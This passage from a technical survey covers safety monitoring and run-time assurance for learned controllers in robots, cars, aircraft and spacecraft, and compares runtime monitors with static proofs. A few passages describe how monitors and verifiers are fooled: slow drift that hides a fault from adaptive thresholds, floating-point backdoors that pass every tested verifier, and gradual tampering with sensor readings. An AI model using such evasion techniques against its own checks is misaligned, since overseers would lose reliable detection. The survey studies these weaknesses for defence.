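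The update must skip failing runs. If it included them, it would limit alarms to 10 per cent of all runs. If the policy failed in 40 per cent of runs, the monitor could then catch at most a quarter of the failures.

For scores between 0 and 1, this rule keeps the overall false alarm rate within $21/N$ of the target after $N$ successful runs, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000. The bound does not assume exchangeability and holds however conditions change. But it applies to the average over the whole deployment, so a quiet period before a change can offset a burst of false alarms after it. In simulated tests with SmolVLA, a policy trained on demonstrations, the false alarm rate stayed near its target through changes in lighting, object colour, camera position and wear, except when lighting and objects changed together.

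Adapting the threshold restores the false alarm rate but doesn't improve how well the monitor separates failing runs from successful ones. On the recorded real-robot runs, the AUROC of a fixed monitor fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after a change of task or policy version. Moving the threshold can't raise the AUROC, because it doesn't change which runs score higher. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* therefore also retrains the last layer of the monitor, which raised the AUROC to 0.66.

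An adaptive threshold can hide a fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) studies the same update applied at every step, without knowledge of which alarms were right. If a fault permanently raises all scores by $\delta$, the monitor raises about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms and then returns to its usual alarm rate while the fault persists. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that is about ten extra alarms. A slow fault is harder to notice. If scores rise by 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate increases by only 0.2 percentage points, even after 10,000 steps have raised the scores by a full unit. Updating only after successful runs reduces this danger, but a fault that raises scores before it causes failures can still push the threshold up.

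*Sequential tests* can warn the operator that conditions have changed and that the calibration may no longer be valid. One kind works like a series of fair bets, starting with 1 point. After each successful run, the operator multiplies the points by 1.5 if the run's highest score is above the normal median and by 0.5 if it is below. Under normal conditions both results are equally likely, so the expected number of points stays at 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 5 per cent. The operator can therefore check after every run and treat 20 points as a warning, without raising the risk of a false warning above that limit. If nine runs in ten land above the median after a change, the points grow by about a third per run and reach 20 after roughly ten runs.

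Atarmla proves a limit on both sequential tests and adaptive thresholds. If a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to $v$ per step in either direction, a fault that pushes the score up at $2v$ while it is drifting down at $v$ produces a net rise of $v$, which looks exactly like harmless drift. A monitor that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two, so it can't reliably detect faults that develop at up to $2v$ per step, however large they become. Detecting them requires other information, such as a direct measurement of motor strength.

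The basic adaptive rule also counts every error equally. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) adjust a controller's safety margin according to the severity of violations as well as their frequency.

### How much a clean record proves

Even under constant conditions, a limited number of runs can support only a limited claim. As the opening section explained, ruling out a failure rate of $p$ takes about $3/p$ runs without a failure. Conversely, after $n$ clean runs, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is

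$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, an operator can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, and after 3,000 a rate below 0.1 per cent.

A target of one failure in a million runs therefore needs about 3 million runs without a failure. At one minute each, these would take a single robot 5.7 years of continuous work. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Retraining the policy would restart the count, because the earlier runs used a different controller.

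The same rule applies to a monitor's detection rate. SMARLA caught all 99 violations on cart-pole, but a monitor that misses 3 per cent of violations on average could also have caught all 99.

Adding a monitor doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and the target is one failure in a million. The monitor can then miss no more than one failure in 1,000, and every alarm must come early enough to prevent the failure. Demonstrating that miss rate takes about 3,000 failures without a miss, and the policy needs about 3 million runs to produce them. Provoking failures in a simulator is much faster, but those failures may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that occur in normal use.

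## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents nothing by itself. Something has to act on it, and a safe response must still exist from the state the system is in at that moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the alarm and the start of braking. If $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $b$ the braking rate, the distance the car needs to stop is

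$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

An alarm raised 40 m from the obstacle counts as a correct detection, but it comes too late to prevent the collision. The car covers 10 m before the brakes engage, slows over the remaining 30 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

The lead time an alarm needs varies from case to case. At 20 m/s, the alarm has to come at least 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 30 m/s, the car needs 105 m to stop, so the alarm has to come at least 3.5 seconds ahead.

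### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* builds in the safe response by combining an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler, trusted fallback controller and a switch that selects which one controls the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one form of *run-time assurance*, the general name for mechanisms that override an unverified controller when necessary.

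The switch can't simply wait until the next state would break the safety property. Like the fast cart in the safety-value example, the system may already be beyond saving by then. The switch has to keep the system in *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep it safe at every later step. If $R$ is the set of recoverable states, $a$ the action the policy proposes, $\pi_b$ the fallback and $f$ the model that predicts the next state, the rule is

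$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in R \\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the current state is in $R$. If the switch allows the policy's action, the next state is in $R$ because the switch has checked that it is. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is also in $R$, because the fallback can keep the system safe from that state by continuing to run. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays in $R$ and stays safe, whatever actions the policy outputs.

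A simpler version of the rule doesn't require predicting the next state. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, designers can shrink $R$ by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and switch as soon as the state leaves this smaller set. If the car holds its speed of 20 m/s and the switch checks it ten times per second, the car moves 2 m between checks, so the switch has to start braking at any distance below 52 m.

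For the car, the stopping-distance formula defines $R$. For a more complicated system, engineers can compute a safe region before deployment, for example with a barrier certificate, but the region they find is often much smaller than the true one, so the switch intervenes too early. The switch can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it safely reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. This is usually easier, but the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the recovery takes. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative and uses reinforcement learning to find switching rules that let the untrusted controller run for longer.

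The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. But it does depend on the model. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 m to stop, and a switch that acts at 52 m is 8 m too late. The learned risk scores from the earlier sections can't replace the rule, because a high score doesn't show whether the fallback can still keep the system safe.

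### Fallbacks without a proof

Proving that a fallback is safe can be difficult, especially for a nonlinear system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by always keeping a checked plan in memory. The system starts with one safe plan and repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback extends this action into a complete plan that should end in a permanently safe condition.
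3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

Suppose the car is 53 m from the obstacle and the policy chooses to keep driving for another tenth of a second. The new plan is to drive 2 m and then brake, which would stop the car 1 m short of the obstacle, so the checker accepts it. At 51 m, the policy again chooses to keep driving. This time the plan would end 1 m past the obstacle, so the checker rejects it. The car carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops 1 m short.

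Every command comes from a plan that has already passed the check, so errors in the policy or the fallback can't make the system unsafe. The proof still relies on the checker and its model being correct. A checker that rejected every new plan would also keep the system safe, but the policy would never get control. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the policy stays in control throughout if its actions always leave a safe way out, the fallback always finds it, and the checker always accepts it.

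The tests used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. An ordinary autopilot steered each aircraft towards the opposite side, and the fallback used the table-trained ACAS Xu networks. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when these networks ran without the checker. A near collision is defined as a distance of less than 500 feet. With the checker and a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

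The checker also interfered less than the networks alone. In a test with four aircraft, the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checker let them pass at 1,600 feet and take more direct routes. Checking can be slow, though. The controllers in this test made a decision every two seconds. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds if the simulations ran one after another.

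### When the policy may take over again

Black-box Simplex returns control to the policy as soon as a new plan passes the check. This is safe, but the system can switch back and forth. If the policy keeps accelerating towards the obstacle, the car brakes until it has room to spare, the policy accelerates again, and the switch soon triggers braking again. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant.

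One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for taking it away. The car might start braking when it has less than 2 m to spare, but return control only when it has 20 m. Another is a *latch*, which keeps the fallback in control for a fixed time, or until the system reaches a certain condition or a person resets it.

A filter can also avoid abrupt switching by changing the policy's action only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that smoothly blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In September 2024, the filter passed all 14 test points on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft, not a learned policy.

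When to return control to the policy depends on what caused the alarm. If the policy made a single bad decision, a return to a safe state may be enough. If a sensor has failed or a motor has weakened, the fault is still there and the model that defines the recoverable states may also be wrong, so a latch that waits for a person makes more sense.

### Shields

A monitor assesses how a run is going, and another component responds. A *shield* intervenes directly, blocking or replacing any action it classifies as unsafe. Unlike a Simplex switch, it doesn't have to hand control to another controller, because the policy can often continue with a different action.

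Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) distinguish two shield designs in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. If a DQN has Q-values of 0.9 for "right" and 0.7 for "left", and the shield removes "right", the controller goes left. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This design is easier to add to an existing policy, but it can disrupt training. If the policy chose "right" and the shield executed "left", the training program has to credit the reward to "left", or the policy will learn the wrong value for "right".

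To compute a shield, engineers need a model of everything relevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid, where wind can push it off course. The algorithm first marks the cells that contain buildings as dangerous. It then marks every cell where, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a marked cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more. An action is safe if every possible result is an unmarked cell. The computation time grows in proportion to the size of the model. The best current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

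Planning for the worst possible wind can rule out almost every useful action. A *probabilistic shield* therefore blocks an action only if the risk of an accident within a certain number of steps would exceed a limit, even if the drone behaved as safely as possible afterwards. The shield applies this limit to each decision separately, so the total risk over a run can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident each time and a safe action has none. A shield with a 10 per cent limit allows the risky action at every step, because the drone could always choose the safe one from then on. A policy that takes the risk all four times has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent.

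Shields can reduce the reward a policy earns, but they don't always. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained drone policies with PPO on a grid where the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. A shield that allowed no risk forced it to fly all the way around, which lowered its final reward. With risk limits of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept further from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more than without a shield.

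A shield depends on the accuracy of its model. If the drone's camera mistakes a building for open sky, the shield will let the drone fly into it. Computing the shield during operation can help when surroundings change, but it takes time. According to an earlier survey by the same group, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), one such method has no upper limit on its computation time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for it to finish.

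### A shield that looks ahead

Replacing an unsafe action with a fixed one, such as "stop", can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that also takes into account which safe action is best for the task. The agent uses Dyna-Q, which stores Q-values in a table instead of a neural network and records the result of each move so that the agent can practise without moving.

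At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's usual choices would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, it copies the Q-values of nearby cells and replays remembered moves among them, replacing unsafe moves with safe ones. After each replayed move, it updates the copy:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The agent loses one point per step, so the value of a route falls if the shield would keep stopping the agent there, and a detour can become the better choice. The agent then picks an action from the updated copy, occasionally choosing at random to escape loops, and a final check replaces the action if it is unsafe.

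Jin and colleagues trained the agent on grids of at most 49 cells and then changed the grids. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the usual path. In the second, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. The table compares the number of steps the agent took with the length of the shortest possible route, averaged over several starting cells.

| Method | Blocked path: steps | Gate: steps | Blocked path: seconds per step | Gate: seconds per step |
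|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | collides | collides | – | – |
| Retrained on the new grid | 1.00 × shortest | 1.35 × shortest | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Shield that stops the agent | stuck | 1.00 × shortest | – | 0.75 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | stuck | 1.07 × shortest | – | 0.86 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 × shortest | 1.06 × shortest | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 × shortest | 1.05 × shortest | 1.76 | 0.97 |

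Looking one step ahead was enough to get past the obstacles without retraining. The simple shield did best at the gate only because waiting was the best plan there. If the gate had stayed closed until step seven or later, a detour would have been quicker, but the simple shield would have kept the agent waiting.

The agent coped with the changed grids because the shield's model included the new obstacles' positions. An obstacle missing from the model would still have caused a collision. Moving obstacles are much harder to avoid. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that had to avoid all of them would leave the agent little room to move.

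### When the system cannot stop

A car can stop and a drone can land, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback has to end in a motion it can repeat safely, such as flying in circles. In Mehmood and colleagues' F-16 tests, the first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. A real aircraft would run out of fuel, so circling mainly gives people time to decide what to do next. A spacecraft near another can use an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance without firing its engines.

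A fallback can also cause harm if it acts at the wrong moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an F-16 pilot is about to hit the ground, levels the wings and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it activated with a faulty navigation sensor, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

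Two fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft might have to climb to avoid the ground and turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace. A single system that handles both dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it takes longer and costs more to develop.

### When a person has to take over

Some systems rely on a person as the fallback, which makes the delay much longer. If the driver of the car at 20 m/s needs five seconds to understand the situation and start braking, the stopping distance grows from 50 m to 140 m. Either the monitor then has to predict danger much further ahead, which usually means more false alarms, or an automatic fallback has to keep the car safe until the driver responds.

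A person may also be unable to respond. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The cockpit played spoken warnings and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the student couldn't react. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

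An automatic response doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait longer and avoid many false alarms. This was essential for Auto GCAS, since a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off, as one pilot told researchers. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

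### Learned controllers in space

Two experiments in 2025 show how such protection works on spacecraft flown by deep reinforcement learning. On 27 May, a policy trained with PPO flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide, inside the International Space Station. It attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*). The robot's software monitored the position error, the distance between where the robot was and where it should have been.

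During the first docking attempt, this error exceeded its threshold, and the software automatically switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the signal to the ground dropped out. Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine why the threshold was exceeded, but suspect that the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. The standard controller also relies on that estimate, so a more serious mistake in it could have affected the fallback too.

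The other experiment took place on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. On 30 October, a policy trained entirely in simulation turned InnoCube to a chosen orientation. The policy controlled three *reaction wheels*, which turn the satellite by spinning faster or slower. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of its kind. An earlier project had tested its software on the European satellite OPS-SAT, but *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) notes that the project's learning algorithm never ran in orbit.

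A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's sensor readings with fixed limits. If the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, for example, the Safety Cage would disable the policy and send no more commands until an operator reset the system. The satellite could drift safely in the meantime because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. This mattered because live contact with the ground lasted at most about 12 minutes at a time. The software also capped the speed of the wheels and the force they could apply.

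The Safety Cage never had to intervene. The original policy had learned without a limit on rotation speed, so the team trained it further with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the limit. In a later test, the retrained policy repeated a manoeuvre seven times and came within one degree of the target on every axis in all seven. These results show much more about the policy than about the Safety Cage, which had no violations to detect. The Safety Cage could also have raised false alarms, since the measured wheel speed once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute without any real change in the satellite's motion.

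Both experiments compared a few measured quantities with fixed limits, and neither needed a learned monitor. Their fallbacks were safe for a slow-moving robot or a drifting satellite. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested harder manoeuvres in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, using drones in place of spacecraft. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning steered the drones, and run-time assurance enforced several limits on position and speed.

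### Aviation standards

For commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours for a failure to count as "extremely improbable". Under the rule from the previous section, showing by testing alone that a system meets this threshold would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure.

Run-time assurance offers another route, because engineers can apply the usual verification standards to the fallback, the monitor and the switch even if they can't apply them to the policy. By June 2022, when Hobbs and colleagues' article appeared, the standards organisation ASTM had published F3269, its first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. It was based on the Simplex architecture and also covered designs with several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft. A second version allowed for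 filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues regarded Simplex as a near-term path to certification but warned that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

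## Static proofs and runtime monitors compared

Static proofs and runtime monitors both support the conclusion that a system will not cause harm, but they rely on different premises. Any of these premises can fail on its own, so it helps to write out both arguments and test each premise separately.

### From a proof to a safe system

Let $R$ be the runs the real system can produce, $M$ the runs the verifier's model allows, $P$ the runs that satisfy the safety property, and $H$ the harmless runs. The argument is a chain of inclusions:

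$$R \subseteq M \subseteq P \subseteq H$$

A verifier proves only that the model satisfies the stated property, and only if the verifier is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false property. For the proof to apply to the real system, the model must contain the system's behaviour, the deployed network must be the verified one, and the starting states and disturbances must stay within the assumed bounds. Even then, the proof rules out the harm only if the property captures it.

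Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, tested how well a model matched reality. They used reinforcement learning to train twelve networks to steer a small car around a corner in a hallway. The networks received 21 readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. For seven of the networks, a verifier proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each network. Some surfaces deflected the laser beams, which made walls look like open gaps (*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Of the seven networks with proofs, five avoided the walls in nine of their ten runs, one did so in two runs, and one hit a wall in every run.

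The researchers also covered most of the reflective surfaces and repeated the test. The networks with a proof now avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs, and Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the proofs correlate strongly with safe behaviour when the model is accurate. But the five networks without a proof did about as well, with 45 safe runs out of 50. A network can be safe even if its proof is unfinished. The remaining crashes came from sensor faults that the model left out, so the proofs could not have predicted them.

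The proof also has to apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers usually analyze networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 1, but a computer working in single precision returns 0 because it rounds $2^{24}+1$ to $2^{24}$. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the right answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to hide switches in image classifiers. The networks behaved well in exact arithmetic but misbehaved on computers that added numbers with a certain precision or in a certain order. The attacks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

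Rounding errors matter much less in networks that nobody has designed to exploit them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested certificates stating that an image classifier gives the same answer for all images within a certain distance of a given image. In ordinary networks, rounding invalidated certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, whereas the certificates in normal use covered distances of 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect before the output. This barely changes the result in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors it caused invalidated 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9 per cent of those for small colour photographs.

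Engineers who trained a controller themselves can therefore probably allow for rounding error with a small margin, for example by proving that an output stays below 0.59 when the limit is 0.6. If they got the weights from someone they don't trust, they need a proved bound on that error, which Murray's method provides for simple classifiers.

More commonly, a proof stops applying because the network is trained further. The small network used earlier to explain bound propagation computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, and its output never exceeds 0.6. If more training changes the 0.5 to 0.65, the output peaks at 0.65 and the 0.6 bound no longer holds.

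One remedy is to verify a range of weights in advance, as *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) does. In the example, a proof for every value from 0.4 to 0.6 would still hold after any update within that range. A wider range allows larger updates but loosens the bounds, so the proof is more likely to fail. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead reuses the case splits from the old proof when checking the new network. This helps less after large changes, when, according to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), many of the old results no longer apply.

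A proof may cover only a narrow range of conditions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a closed-loop system of two aircraft and the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained on a lookup table. They assumed that sensors are perfect, every instruction is obeyed instantly and the intruder flies straight. Their method rounds the state to a grid before the networks receive it, then works backwards from every possible collision. They proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks allowed a near collision.

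Other bounds depend on how people behave. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover to analyse car controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It assumes that each car ahead in the lane is slower than the one in front of it. Drivers approaching the back of a traffic jam would break that assumption.

A safety property may hold without ruling out harm. Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern a single pass through a network, not whether the aircraft will collide. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

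Finally, verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a trained network, because the verifier modelled rounding inaccurately. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems, but the program that issues the certificates is separate Python code that has no machine-checked proof, so a certificate could still be wrong.

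### From an alarm to a safe system

The argument for a monitored system has four premises. The signal changes before the failure, the threshold comes from runs like the present one, the alarm leaves enough time, and the fallback works. None of these has to hold every time, so the argument works with probabilities. If $p$ is the chance that the policy alone would fail, and $q_1$ to $q_4$ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

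$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,(1 - q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4)$$

Suppose a policy would fail once in 1,000 runs without a monitor. The monitor's signal changes before 95 per cent of these failures and crosses the threshold in 95 per cent of those cases. When it does, there is enough time to intervene in 90 per cent of cases, and the fallback then works 98 per cent of the time. Together, these steps prevent only about 80 per cent of failures, although each succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. The system still fails about once in 4,900 runs, not counting any harm caused by needless interventions.

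If all five premises of a static proof hold, the chance of the specified harm is zero. If any of them fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer supports any estimate of that chance.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor in simulation on one of the controllers that Ivanov and colleagues had trained. A network predicts the car's path over the next five steps, and the monitor raises an alarm if that path comes too close to a wall. Under normal conditions, the monitor predicted only 40 per cent of violations when it used the forecast alone. With a safety margin that adapts to recent forecasting errors, it predicted 90 per cent, but only 56 per cent of its alarms were correct.

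Removing five LiDAR readings cut the share of violations the monitor predicted from 90 to 56 per cent. The adaptive margin's mathematical guarantee holds however conditions change, but it covers only the average share of steps on which the forecasting error stays within the margin. Few steps come just before a crash, so a monitor can meet the guarantee and still miss many crashes. Training the forecasting network further on runs with the fault raised the share of violations predicted to 94 per cent. The monitor therefore needed data from runs with the fault, including crashes, before it could warn of crashes reliably.

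The warnings also left little time to react. The real car takes ten readings per second, so five steps take half a second. At its top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, the car travels about 1.2 metres in that time, in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. An automatic response might be quick enough, but a person would react too slowly.

A fallback can also fail. Mehmood and colleagues used ACAS Xu networks as the fallback in their F-16 tests. In the case where these networks turn an aircraft back towards an intruder, a monitor that raised its alarm on time would have handed control to the component that causes the collision. Their design guards against this by simulating the fallback's plan before using it.

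### Checking a space and checking a path

Monitoring takes much less computation than proof, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows by counting grid points. Suppose a safety condition can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Between points $c/L$ apart, it changes by at most $c$, so if it holds at every point with a margin of $c$, it also holds between them. A proof must cover the whole state space, which takes about $(L/c)^d$ points for $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1, while a monitor checks only the path the system follows, which takes about $L/c$ points for a path of length 1.

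Checking the whole space at 100 points per variable takes $100^4$, or 100 million, checks for cart-pole, which has four variables. A satellite approaching another has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and needs $10^{12}$ checks, which take about 12 days at a million per second. Checking a single path takes about 100 checks, or a ten-thousandth of a second. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, the whole space would take around 30 billion years, while a path would still take about 100 checks.

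Real verifiers do much better than checking grid points one by one because they check whole regions at once. In the 2026 competition, one tool needed only half a minute to prove a property of a quadrotor with 12 variables over a limited set of starting states. The grid count shows how quickly the problem can grow, but it doesn't predict how long a particular proof will take.

Runtime monitoring takes less computation than a static proof, but it covers only one run. For the satellite, checking as many points as the full grid contains would take at least ten billion runs, even if no two runs passed through the same point. At one run per minute, that would take at least 19,000 years.

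A runtime monitor has to check the system during the run because nobody knows in advance what path the system will take. The monitor therefore can't help anyone decide whether to deploy the controller, and it may find a problem when little time remains. To give any warning, it also has to check the whole region of states the system could reach in the near future. If that region is ten grid points wide in each of six variables, each look ahead takes a million checks.

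### Six cases

The table compares the two methods on six kinds of problem.

| Case | Static proof | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | No longer applies unless the model includes the fault | Can help if the monitor's own inputs are sound |
| Wrong dynamics model | Applies within the range of dynamics it covers | Detects large changes better than small ones |
| Rare bad state | Can find it or rule it out | May have no examples to learn from |
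| State with no way back | Can show that the system never gets there | Has to raise the alarm earlier |
| Altered observations | Applies up to a stated size of change | A careful attacker can avoid the alarm |
| Policy too large, world without equations | No closed-loop proof available | Works, but misses failures |

A monitor has the advantage when a sensor breaks. Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the LiDAR faults in simulation, but they couldn't train a controller that coped with them, so there was no robust controller to verify. Missing readings, however, are among the easiest faults to detect, as Mittag and colleagues found on their lunar lander. The monitor still needs accurate information. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor receives the car's exact position. If the car calculates its position from the same LiDAR, a fault could give both the controller and the monitor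 wrong information. Some faults also produce plausible readings. Hodge and colleagues mention software that confuses Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a temperature of 30 is plausible on either scale.

A proof can tolerate an error in the dynamics model if engineers allow for it in advance. The car proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* assumes only that the brakes deliver at least a certain deceleration. If the brakes normally deliver 5 m/s², a proof that assumes only 4 m/s² still holds after some wear, but the car has to keep a longer distance. Below 4 m/s², the proof no longer applies. A general monitor of unusual movements may not detect such gradual wear, since even the best detector on the lunar lander did poorly when movements changed by only 15 per cent. A monitor that measures the braking rate directly can detect the wear more easily.

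Proof is most useful against rare bad states. Bak and Tran's method usually found a near collision in less than a minute. They also simulated random encounters between two aircraft in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 near collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in 21 million encounters. A monitor trained on a batch of the second kind would most likely have had no failures to learn from. A monitor that simulates the next few minutes could still catch such a case if its model is accurate.

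*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined the five best policies on a simple navigation task. All five seemed safe in tests, but a verifier found inputs on which each behaved unsafely. The check covered single decisions but not how the system would reach these inputs, so some of them may never occur in a real run.

A safety proof has to exclude starting states from which no controller can guarantee safety. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s behind another travelling at 10 m/s. The rear car can count on braking at 5 m/s² and stops in 40 metres. The front car might brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 6.25 metres. If the cars' reference points must stay 5 metres apart, the initial gap has to exceed $40 - 6.25 + 5 = 38.75$ metres. The car proof excludes smaller gaps and shows that a car starting with enough room always keeps enough. A monitor has to raise its alarm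 before the gap becomes too small, because after that even a correct alarm is too late to guarantee safety.

Attackers who alter observations are harder for both methods to handle. A verifier can prove that a policy's decision stays safe for every change to a reading up to a certain size. But Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy robust at every step can still fail when small errors build up over a long run. A closed-loop proof can cover this buildup by treating the altered readings as a disturbance, but only up to the chosen size. A LiDAR ray that misses a wall can be wrong by several metres, far more than such proofs usually allow.

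Runtime monitors do not have the size limit that static proofs have, but their thresholds depend on new runs resembling old ones, and an attacker has good reason to make them differ. If an attacker shifts a cart's position reading by 0.01 units per step, no single change looks suspicious, but after 100 steps the reading is off by a whole unit. The cart could then leave the track while the reading still shows one unit of room.

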